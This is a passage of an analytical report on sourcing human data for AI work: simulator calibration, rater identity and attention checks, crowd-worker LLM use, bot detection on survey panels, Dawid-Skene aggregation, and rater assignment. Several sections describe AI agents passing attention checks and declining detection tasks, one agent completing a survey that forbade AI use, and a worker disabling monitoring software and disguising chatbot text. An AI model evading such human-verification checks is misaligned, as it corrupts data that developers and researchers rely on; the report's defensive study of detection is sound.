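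For training, it matters more that simulated customers behave in a wide range of ways than that each behaviour is as common as it is in reality. An agent that always receives the order number in the first message is unlikely to learn to ask for it. The developer can make vague, impatient and mistaken customers more common than they really are, so that the agent gets enough practice with them. Using several models to simulate customers should also make it harder for the agent to adapt to the habits of one.

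Neither study trained an agent, so neither measured the plausible harm from training with unrealistic customers. Wang and colleagues' models improved on τ²-bench even though their training included no conversations with customers. But the customers in τ²-bench are simulated too, so the result doesn't show that the models would serve people better. Developers who train and test a model with the same simulator can't learn this from their test results either.

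### A human sample for calibrating a simulator

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain. The developer should use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a separate set, with different people and tasks, to test it.

At a success rate of about 64%, 100 human conversations give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take each participant 35 to 40 minutes, so 400 conversations would take 100 people about 63 hours in total. Hakimi and colleagues' raters cost an average of roughly $16 an hour, including Prolific's fee. At that rate, the 400 conversations would cost about $1,000. Professional users, such as doctors, would cost far more.

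If the developer uses half of these conversations to improve the simulator, the remaining 200 give a margin of error of about 7 points. Each dialect or customer group that needs its own estimate also requires about 200 test conversations. Adding tasks is better than having many people repeat the same few, because results vary so much between tasks.

The developer should compare success rates overall and at each difficulty level, as well as how people and the simulator share information and respond to mistakes. Testing a second group of people shows how much difference to expect between human samples. As with routing, the developer should repeat the check when the model or prompt changes.

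Small differences between agents are much more expensive to confirm. Measuring a gap to within two points would take about 4,400 human conversations with each agent, or roughly $11,000 per agent at the same rate. Without a sample of that size, a developer should treat a two-point lead in simulation as a tie.

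## Confirming that a rater is a real, attentive person doing the work

A human sample can correct a user simulator, an LLM judge or a routing threshold only if people produced it. Providers often promise "verified humans", a phrase that can cover four separate claims, and a rater can satisfy three of them and fail the other. Having the right skills is a separate matter.

| Claim | Usual checks | What the checks miss |
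|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to a real person | Identity document, selfie, phone number | An owner who sells or lends the account |
| That person is doing the work | Device and location records, video calls | A substitute whose device and location look normal |
| The person is paying attention | Attention questions, gold items, timing | Carelessness on the items that have no check |
| The answers are the person's own | Records of typing and pasting, human review, tests for automated agents | A model's advice that leaves no trace in the answer |

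### Genuine accounts with someone else at the keyboard

To confirm that a real person owns an account, a provider typically asks for a government identity document and a selfie, and uses software to compare the faces. A liveness test, which asks the person to blink or turn their head, makes it harder to pass with a photograph. CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online surveys, requires an identity document and a matching selfie before anyone can take part. It argues that an AI agent could get past this step only with a stolen identity or a compromised account. But the check happens before the work starts, so it doesn't stop the owner from handing the account to someone else later.

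AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering accounts on Prolific, Outlier (Scale AI's platform for AI-training work) and similar services. The motive is pay, which varies by country. Workers in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that they used accounts registered elsewhere and split the earnings, and one said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another contact asked a reporter posing as a Spanish resident to open an account for him. The reporters stopped the sign-up when Outlier requested the reporter's photo ID, which would have been genuine. One seller took $100 from them and delivered nothing, so traders' claims don't reliably show how common account trading is.

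Location records catch some of these substitutes. Providers can easily recognise the internet addresses of commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location, but other services make the traffic look as if it comes from an ordinary home. Device records can also reveal when one computer logs in to many accounts. Bhatia (2026), in *From strategy to algorithms*, describes how Prolific combines several models, each analysing different behaviour, into a score for how likely someone is to be a bad actor, and passes difficult cases to staff. Such systems do catch people. One organiser complained to AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why. When the reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work, it described its safeguards but did not answer directly.

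A video call is a more direct test. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. When his team showed these respondents pictures of objects whose names differ in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian name. The team then interviewed problematic respondents by video and concluded that many supposed bots were people abroad with limited English. During a call, a developer can compare the rater's face with the identity document and ask the rater to explain a recent answer, but this confirms only who was on the call.

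### Attention questions, gold items and timing

A genuine account holder can do worthless work that identity checks and AI detectors would not flag. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Attention questions, such as an instruction to select "disagree", catch people who don't read, but not people who read the instructions and then answer carelessly. Gold items that look like the normal work are a better test. Suppose a rater compares ten pairs in which one response is clearly better, and the pass mark is eight. Someone choosing at random has a 5% chance of passing, while a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, those figures fall to about 2%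 and 1%. Gold items are less useful for matters of taste, because a careful rater may simply disagree with the expected answer.

Honest people also have lapses. The psychologist Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. He also said that a momentary lapse doesn't make all of a person's answers bad. A developer should therefore look for repeated failures before removing anyone.

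Timing is a weak signal, especially for finding people who use AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Those suspected of using a language model took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a comprehension question that current models answer easily, 67% of the suspected users were correct, compared with 91% of the others. Differences between platforms may explain part of both gaps, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific.

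### How often crowd workers use models

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the first widely cited estimate of language model use among crowd workers, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts and estimated, from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, that 33–46% used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the rate at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models, and making it harder with measures such as disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. In a 2024 survey, 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

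Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI use varied widely by platform. In the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text into every open-ended answer, or admitted to using AI. The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The researchers also had no independent proof of who had used AI.

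Their results for individual checks are useful to anyone designing a rating task:

- **Pasting:** Pasted text was the most useful signal, but it misses someone who retypes a model's answer.
- **Switching tabs:** Flagging people who often left the survey page gave the same verdict as the main rules 80% of the time. Flagging nobody would have done so 77% of the time.
- **Asking afterwards:** Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, though the paste records flagged some of them. On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted it.
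- **Open-ended attention questions:** Asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI had uncertain results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to promise not to use it, the share suspected of using it fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The restriction may have replaced some AI answers with bad human ones.

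Some professional data workers also use AI to do their work, though nobody has published a reliable rate. Cox found that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for this, on projects that can involve more than 10,000 people. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. An internal document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Contractors said the signs of AI use included repetitive wording and very fast completion.

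These methods depend on written text, so they cannot show whether a model made the choice when a rater only clicks on the better of two responses. The developer can ask for a short written reason on some items, or look for raters who agree with a popular model far more often than their colleagues do. Agreement alone does not prove that a rater used the model, since both may be right.

Working conditions can also encourage cheating. Tech Policy Press reports that people classifying content for Meta through the data provider Appen often used ChatGPT because they were under pressure and lacked adequate guidelines. Clearer instructions and realistic time limits may therefore prevent some AI use that software would struggle to detect.

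### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete the whole task without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an agent 300 times on each of 20 standard attention questions. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Researchers sometimes try to detect agents by setting tasks that are easy for models and hard for people, but this agent declined 97.7% of them.

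Westwood also calculated that in seven close national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 biased responses would have put the other candidate ahead. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so 52 is about 3% of an average sample. A similarly small share of biased ratings could reverse a comparison between two almost equally popular chatbots.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is very different from staying undetected in a panel, where an agent would need an account, a believable history and behaviour that did not look suspicious across many studies. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed that attention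 questions can't stop a capable agent, but he did not measure how many agents are taking surveys.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 comparison funded by Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Its software flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like output from old-fashioned scripts than from language models.

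Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in earlier testing Prolific's software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples this small, either error rate could still be as high as 2.4%, and a new kind of agent might evade detection better than the five tested. Westwood objected that Prolific hadn't let outside researchers test the software.

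*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and about 40% on Mechanical Turk. If honest people fail at the same rate online and the tests catch every agent, the estimated share of agents is:

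(failure rate − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

That gives about 4% for Prolific, 8% for CloudResearch and 39% for Mechanical Turk. The estimates are too high if people are less careful online than in person, and too low if some agents pass.

The two comparisons used different tests, so they may have counted different things. Prolific's software detects signs of automation and doesn't count a person who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT. Both comparisons found by far the highest rates on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, though its workers may have moved elsewhere. The Prolific-funded comparison also found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance. Panels that recruit their own members did best and had the lowest cost per acceptable answer. Prolific is such a panel and benefits from this conclusion, but Sulik, an academic, also considers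 careless people a bigger problem than bots.

Agents will probably become harder to detect. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on a survey that asked participants not to use AI. Claude and Gemini each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. These refusals depend on how the companies trained their products, and someone who builds an agent to earn money has no reason to make it refuse. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against determined attackers. It describes writing-heavy tasks as the most vulnerable, and supervised work or work by people with verified identities as less vulnerable.

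### Prolific's refund guarantee

Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers customers "twice your money back" for AI agents in their studies. The refund is in Prolific credits and covers the participant's pay, the platform fee and any VAT. The conditions are narrow:

- The study must use one of four supported survey tools, with Prolific's bot check switched on.
- The bot check must rate the submission "low authenticity". A "mixed" result doesn't count, and neither does the customer's own evidence.
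- The guarantee excludes people who paste in answers from a chatbot, which Prolific looks for with a separate check.
- The study must have started after March 31, 2026 and within the campaign period, and researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil are not eligible.

The guarantee therefore compensates customers only for agents that Prolific detects during a study. Prolific pays nothing for agents it misses, so the offer is weak evidence that few get through. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cites "100% accuracy in internal testing" for the bot check but also accepts that agents' abilities are real and will keep improving.

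### What 20% contamination does to a dataset

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 preference labels at $1.30 each, the crowdworker price in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, and 200 of them secretly come from a model. The developer has paid $260 for those 200 labels, which would have cost about $2 if bought directly from a model. If the developer wanted only human labels, the $1,300 total bought 800 of them, at about $1.63 each.

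The labels may also give the wrong answer. If c is the share of labels that come from a model, h is the share of people who prefer a given response and a is the share of model labels that favour it, the measured share is:

m = (1 − c)h + ca

Suppose the developer wants to know whether most people prefer longer answers, and 20% of the labels come from a model instead of a person. If 45% of people prefer longer answers but the model chooses them 90% of the time, the measured share is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 90% = 54%. The developer wrongly concludes that most people prefer longer answers. The bias, c(a − h), is 0.2 × (90% − 45%) = 9 percentage points. Buying ten times as many labels would cut the margin of error from about 3 points to 1 but leave the bias unchanged.

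A developer who knows roughly how a model answers can estimate the share of human labels that give a particular answer, h, using h = (m − ca)/(1 − c). Here m is the share of all labels that give that answer, c is the share of labels that came from the model, and a is the share of the model's labels that give that answer. For example, if m is 54% and a is 90%, h is 50% when c is 10% and 39% when c is 30%. If the conclusion changes within the plausible range of c, the developer needs better data.

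Contamination also makes LLM judges look better than they are. Suppose a judge agrees with people 70% of the time and with the model some raters secretly use 95% of the time. If that model produced 20% of the labels, the judge's measured agreement is 75%, and the developer may give the judge work that people should do. Contamination can also hide differences of opinion in open-ended answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared human answers from before ChatGPT with generated ones and found the generated ones more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups.

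### Rejected workers, privacy and delay

Every check wrongly rejects some honest people, and they make up a larger share of the rejections when cheating is rare. Suppose a check costs ten cents per label, catches 90% of model answers and wrongly rejects 5% of human ones. Its effect on 1,000 labels in the example above would be:

| | 20% from a model | 2% from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers rejected | 180 | 18 |
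| Human answers rejected | 40 | 49 |
| Human share of rejections | 18% | 73% |
| Bias before and after the check | 9.0 and 1.2 points | 0.9 and 0.1 points |
| Cost per human answer before and after | $1.63 and $1.84 | $1.33 and $1.50 |

The costs assume that the developer pays for rejected work, as Xu and Malkin did. Refusing to pay would save money, but honest raters whose work was wrongly rejected would go unpaid. Prolific warns that its bot check may wrongly flag people who use assistive technology, and someone who uses AI only to correct their grammar can look the same as someone who uses it to write the whole answer. Staff should therefore review the evidence and let the rater respond before closing an account.

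Closer monitoring also intrudes more on people's privacy. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and internet addresses, and told participants so in advance. CloudResearch also analyses recordings of whole sessions. Xu and Malkin treat screen recording as a last resort, because it is more invasive and people can still get around it. Screen recordings can capture private messages or a client's documents, and someone has to store them securely and review them. A developer should ask what a provider collects and how long it keeps it. If a record that someone pasted text is enough, the developer should prefer that to a recording of the entire screen.

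Strict requirements also slow recruitment, especially for small groups. In Bhatia's example, Prolific has 4,000 active participants in Brazil, but only 76 remain once a customer asks for people who give to charity and don't live with family. If half of those refused screen recording, 38 would be left. The people who accept may also differ from those who refuse, which would introduce a new bias.

### When verification is worth its price

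The amount of checking should depend on how the developer will use the data. Confirming that a person wrote the answers adds little if a program can test them or if a model has already passed a fair comparison with people on the same task, because a correct answer is then equally useful whoever wrote it.

Authorship matters most when the data is meant to show what people think or will be the standard for judging a model. To decide whether contamination is a problem, the developer can compare the likely bias with the difference they need to detect. In the preference example, 2% contamination shifts the result by 0.9 points. This hardly matters if one response leads by 20 points, but it could change which of two nearly equal models ranks higher. When models are that close, the developer can supervise some raters and compare their answers with the rest. About 400 supervised answers would give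 a margin of error of 5 points, enough to detect the 9-point bias above but not a bias of 1 point.

Checking each expert individually can be worthwhile because each item they write is expensive. Suppose 20 experts write 1,000 items at $20 each. A half-hour video interview with every expert costs $1,200 if the expert and the interviewer are each paid $60 an hour. The interviews pay for themselves if they keep at least 60 model-written items, or 6%, out of the dataset. They are worth doing even if they keep out fewer items when the dataset will be used to decide whether a medical or legal system is ready to release.

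## Matching raters to tasks

A real, attentive rater can still be unsuited to a task. After confirming who its raters are, a provider has to predict how well each one will do on a given kind of work, then divide their limited hours between tasks.

### Signals of skill

Providers collect a lot of information about raters before work starts. White told Asplund that Prolific's customers can choose people by credentials, experience, past performance, behaviour and a growing number of personality traits. More than 5,000 participants have qualified for AI work through Prolific's own training. Contrary Research reports that Mercor uses AI to vet applicants. One worker told 科技迷M that Mercor's AI interviewer seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it.

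There is little evidence that most of these signals predict good labels. Credentials show that someone has studied a field, but people with the same credentials can work very differently, as in the study of Polish medical exams, where one of the six experts was an outlier. A broad credential can also hide gaps, since a chemist may know polymers but not proteins. Yoshikawa, Iwakura and colleagues investigated assigning raters to this sort of specialist text automatically, based on their expertise (*Tell Me What You Read*, 2021).

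Entry tests are closer to the real work, but providers rarely learn how the people who failed would have done. In the TikTok study, the people who passed the test still agreed only moderately. A provider could measure a test's value by admitting a few people who narrowly failed and comparing their later work with that of the people who passed. The same method would work for AI interviews, which may reward people who speak confidently about a subject.

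Personality is the most speculative signal. White says customers increasingly ask for traits such as resilience, which helps people cope with reviewing disturbing material, but this demand isn't evidence that personality scores predict accuracy. Language and background are more clearly useful, because native speakers can judge tone that others miss, and demographic groups can answer questions about safety differently, though age and nationality are weak evidence of whether someone can check arithmetic.

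A rater's record on similar tasks is better evidence. Some customers rely on approval rates. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023), for example, required Mechanical Turk workers to have at least 50 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Approval shows only that earlier customers accepted the work, perhaps without checking it. Gold items measure accuracy directly, but a few give only a rough estimate. Someone who gets 18 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 68% to 99%.

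Agreement with other raters can add to this evidence without any gold items. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, estimated raters' ability on six datasets, first without the correct answers and then with them. The two sets of estimates matched well on every dataset except one of labelled images. Their simplest model comes from the theory of school tests:

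probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the rater's ability and β is the item's difficulty. A rater with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being right on an item of difficulty 0. A better rater, with an ability of 3, has only a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 2. When a router sends experts only the hard items, their raw accuracy can therefore make them look worse than generalists unless it is adjusted for difficulty.

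### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy score hides the direction of a rater's mistakes. One person may miss dangerous medical advice while another flags harmless advice, and a developer should interpret their answers differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these patterns for patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method estimates the labels and the raters' errors together:

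1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater gives each answer for each true label. This table of rates is the rater's confusion matrix. Also estimate how common each label is.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the results barely change.

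In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to:

sₖ × π₁ₖ × π₂ₖ × … × πₙₖ

The term sₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k, and πⱼₖ is the probability that rater j would give the answer they gave if k were correct.

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's medical answers are unsafe. Anna flags 95% of the unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones, while Ben and Carla each flag 50% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Now suppose Anna flags an answer that Ben and Carla accept. The score for "unsafe" is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0475, and the score for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0144. The answer therefore has about a 77% chance of being unsafe, even though the majority accepted it.

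*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, some from deliberately bad raters. Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Its advantage was about three points without the bad raters. It was about nine to eleven points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Giving each rater a single reliability weight barely improved on majority voting.

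Results on real data are less consistent. Wullschleger and colleagues found that Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of similar-looking animals, where people confuse particular pairs of species. Their own models, which also allow for item difficulty, recovered the labels best on four of the six datasets, but by small margins.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, given the true label. If Ben and Carla learned the same wrong rule, their agreement makes both look reliable and makes Anna look careless. Gold items can prevent this. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video and sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each rater's errors on it as the starting point for the calculation. For its in-house experts, who had no such record, it started with a strong assumption that they were accurate.

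### Three crowdworkers or one expert

Combining votes can make up for some lack of skill. Suppose three crowdworkers each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 95% for a single expert. Five crowdworkers reach 94.2% and seven reach 96.7%.

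Whether they are also cheaper depends on how rare the expertise is. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports pay of $100 an hour or more for specialists, and *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) describes rates of $150 or more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate in October. If the provider keeps a third of what the customer pays, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the customer $150. The crowdworkers in the TikTok study cost roughly $16 an hour including fees.

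The table assumes that each judgement takes five minutes. In the last two columns, all crowdworkers give the same wrong answer to 10% or 20% of the questions. Each crowdworker is still 80% accurate overall, and any other mistakes are independent.

| Who answers | Cost per item | No shared errors | Shared errors on 10% | Shared errors on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker | $1.33 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
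| Three crowdworkers | $4.00 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| Seven crowdworkers | $9.33 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 80% |
| One expert | $12.50 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Without shared errors, seven crowdworkers are cheaper and more accurate than the expert. If they share errors on 10% of the questions, no number of crowdworkers can exceed 90% accuracy, and the expert is the best choice in the table once a wrong label costs more than about $105. At 20%, extra votes raise the cost without improving accuracy. If the expert is a lawyer paid $400 an hour, the same judgement costs $50, so the crowd remains the better choice until errors become much more expensive.

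*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of this limit. As a group grows, its majority ends up wrong on exactly those cases where each member is more likely to be wrong than right. For voters whose answers have a correlation of γ, it also gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would be equally stable:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. In the 10% example above, the correlation is about 0.44, so even a very large crowd is worth little more than two independent voters.

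Majority voting among real raters can be much less accurate than it would be if their errors were independent. In one of the datasets that Wullschleger and colleagues used, ten people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average rater was right 83.6% of the time, so a majority vote with independent errors would have been right about 99% of the time, but the actual majority was right on only 89.3% of items. Some of the shortfall could come from less accurate raters labelling more items, since the average counts every rater equally. That alone would explain the shortfall only if the typical label were right about 69% of the time. The shortfall was smaller on a set of everyday photographs with three labels each, where voting raised accuracy from 82.1% to 91.2%.

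A developer can often get better labels for the same money by varying the number of votes per item. *Budget-Optimized Crowdworker Allocation* recommends fewer people for easy items and more for difficult ones. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) analyses a simple way to do this, collecting votes until one answer leads by a set number. If raters vote independently and are each right 80% of the time, stopping at a lead of two gives 94.1% accuracy with an average of 2.9 votes, compared with 89.6% for a fixed three votes. In its simulations, the predicted quality hardly changed when raters' skill varied widely around the same average, but it was sensitive to correlation between votes. With a required lead of two, for example, collection stops on a wrong answer if the first two raters share a misconception.

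Before using a crowd for expert work, a developer can have an expert label about 200 items and check how often several crowdworkers give the same wrong answer. If this is common, clearer instructions may help. If they don't, the developer needs people with different training, because adding more from the same pool won't fix the problem.

### Assignment under limits

A provider can't give every item to its best rater. Experts have limited hours, and *A workload-dependent task assignment policy for crowdsourcing* reports evidence that people's accuracy changes with their workload. Capping each rater's share of the items also stops one person's habits from dominating the data. For this reason, *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* limited each crowdworker to 20% of the tweets in a task.

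When each rater can take only a limited number of tasks, it can be a mistake to give people the work they do best. Suppose a provider has 100 tax questions and 100 contract questions, and two raters who can each answer 100. Dana is right on 95% of tax questions and 90% of contract questions. Eli is right on 90% of tax questions and 60% of contract questions. They get 155 right if Dana takes the tax questions and Eli takes the contracts, but 180 if they swap, because Eli is almost as good as Dana at tax and much worse at contracts.

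Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba (守山, 中山 and 馬場, 2024) extend this reasoning to many items and many checkers, which may be people or models, in *マッチング数制約下でのアノテーション検証割り当ての自動化* ("Automating the assignment of annotation checks under limits on the number of matches"). Each checker decides whether existing labels are correct. The paper's method has two steps.

The first step predicts who suits each item. A language model turns the text of the item into numerical features, and a small neural network learns from items with known answers to give each checker a weight, w. A checker earns a reward during this training only when it was right:

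reward = (1 − α) + α/n

Here n is the number of checkers who got the item right, and α sets how much extra credit goes to those who succeed where others fail. At α = 0, every correct answer earns 1. At α = 1, a correct answer earns 1 if only one checker was right and 1/4 if four were. The extra credit should help the network identify checkers with rare expertise.

The second step is a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution within fixed limits. It chooses the assignment that maximises:

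Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

The value of eᵢⱼ is 1 if checker j gets item i and 0 if not. Each item must go to exactly one checker, and checker j can get at most Nⱼ items. The provider sets these caps according to its budget.

The researchers tested the method on facts that six models had extracted from text, with experts supplying the correct verdicts. They first divided the items equally between a vote among the six models and a vote among ten crowdworkers. The method's assignments were right 80.0% of the time without the extra credit and 80.9% with the best of 11 settings, so the small gain could be chance. Both results beat random assignment within the same caps. When the researchers then treated the six models as separate checkers, the method again beat random assignment, but the extra credit made the results worse.

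守山 and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. Their experiments don't show how well the method matches individual people to tasks, because every human verdict came from a vote of ten. Predicting a single expert's strengths takes many gold items for each type of work, which is expensive when the group changes every month. For a small team, a table of each person's accuracy on four or five types of task may be enough for the linear program.

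The weights should also reflect rater fees and the harm from errors when these differ between items. A provider can have the program minimise the expected cost of errors plus the rater's fee, instead of maximising predicted accuracy. This reserves the most expensive experts for items where a mistake matters most.

### Disagreement and representative samples

All these methods assume that each item has a right answer, so they treat disagreement as noise. But people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive without anyone being wrong. In such cases, Dawid-Skene would give less weight to people who consistently disagree with the majority. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability scores could be similarly biased against people with valid minority views.

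A developer can find out which case applies by giving raters some of the same items again a few weeks later. Suppose raters contradict their own earlier answers 10% of the time and one another 35% of the time. Carelessness explains roughly 10 points of that disagreement, perhaps somewhat more if raters remembered their earlier answers, and the rest reflects stable differences between people. Those differences could be opinions or different readings of the instructions, so the developer should ask raters for their reasons and clarify any ambiguous rules. If the remaining disagreement follows age, country or another group difference, more votes from the same mix of people won't settle it.

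The sample then has to represent the people whose views the developer wants to measure. Suppose half of a product's users are under 40, but 80% of the raters are. If 70% of the younger group and 40% of the older group prefer a blunt reply, 64% of the raters will prefer it, compared with 55% of users.

Quotas prevent this by recruiting the two groups in the right proportions. If the data already exists, the developer can weight each answer by the group's share of users divided by its share of raters. Younger raters get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the estimate back to 55%. Weighting costs precision. With weights w, the effective sample size is:

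(Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 raters in this example, it is 640, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 640 properly balanced raters.

Weighting can't supply the views of a group that is missing from the panel. It also depends on the older people on a panel resembling older users in general, and people who sign up for online work may be unusually comfortable with technology. To report results for each group separately, the developer also needs enough people in each. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 400 raters per group, so ten groups would need about 4,000 people. Asking the same 40 people many more questions wouldn't make up for having too few raters, because it would measure those 40 people's opinions more precisely without adding anyone else's.

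Many tasks mix facts and opinions. Clinicians can check whether a reply about a diagnosis is correct, while patients judge whether its tone is kind. Splitting the rating form into separate questions lets a provider choose raters by skill for the first and by background for the second.

### Working conditions and data quality

Even well-matched raters can't do the job properly if they have too little time. Almost every worker interviewed for 科技迷M's feature said that projects became more demanding while time limits and pay fell. A retail expert on one Mercor project wrote requests designed to make a model fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to make her requests harder, then had another chatbot make the text look less like AI writing.

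Cutting the time limit from eight hours to three and a half lowers the pay per task by about 56%. But if 80% of tasks were usable under the old limit, the saving disappears once that share falls to 35%, even before counting the cost of extra checks. It can disappear sooner if machine-written tasks are mistaken for human work.

Time pressure also distorts the measurements that providers use to match people to tasks. Another worker feared that Mercor would remove him for being slow, so he stopped the timer while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he exceeded the limit. The provider's records then understated how long tasks took, which could make an unrealistic deadline look reasonable. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

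Stopping projects suddenly affects the supply of trained people. A writer named Katya had worked for two days on a project she enjoyed when it paused, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. A later project paid her $8 an hour less for harder work. Longreads (2026) published a screenwriter's account of being hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

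Each restart costs money. In the TikTok study, the qualification test and pilot took nearly a third of the raters' paid time. Training an expert for three hours at $60 an hour adds $3 to each hour of useful work if the expert stays for 60 hours, and more than $11 if the project ends after 16. New raters also have no record on gold items or of past agreement, so the provider loses its best evidence for assigning work.

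Developers may not notice these drawbacks, because replacements are easy to find. The feature links the supply of applicants to a weak job market. It reports that the careers platform Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings in August 2025 than a year earlier, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Having many applicants helps a provider fill a project quickly, but the replacements lack the experience of people who had learned the project's rules.

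The effect of unclear guidelines has been measured better. On one task in the political study, rewriting the codebook more than doubled agreement among the same three students. A provider that replaced the students instead would have paid for new recruits without fixing the cause of the disagreement. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and time pressure among the workers' problems.

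The workers' accounts show how bad conditions can damage data but not how often they do, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. A developer can measure the effect by giving a random half of the raters more time or higher pay, then comparing the two halves on gold items, blind expert review and the share who return for the next batch. If extra time costs $5 per task and raises the share of usable tasks from 60% to 80%, it pays for itself when a task otherwise costs more than $15 to produce and check.

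## Dividing evaluation work between AI judges and people

Experts' time is often most valuable in evaluation, where their labels determine what a developer believes about a model. An LLM judge can score thousands of answers for the price of a few expert labels, but its repeated mistakes matter more in evaluation than in training. A model can learn well from somewhat inaccurate labels, and a later test can show whether it did. In an evaluation, the judge's average score is the final result, so no later step corrects its mistakes.

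### Why more judged items don't remove bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for a judge's bias when every answer is either good or bad:

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

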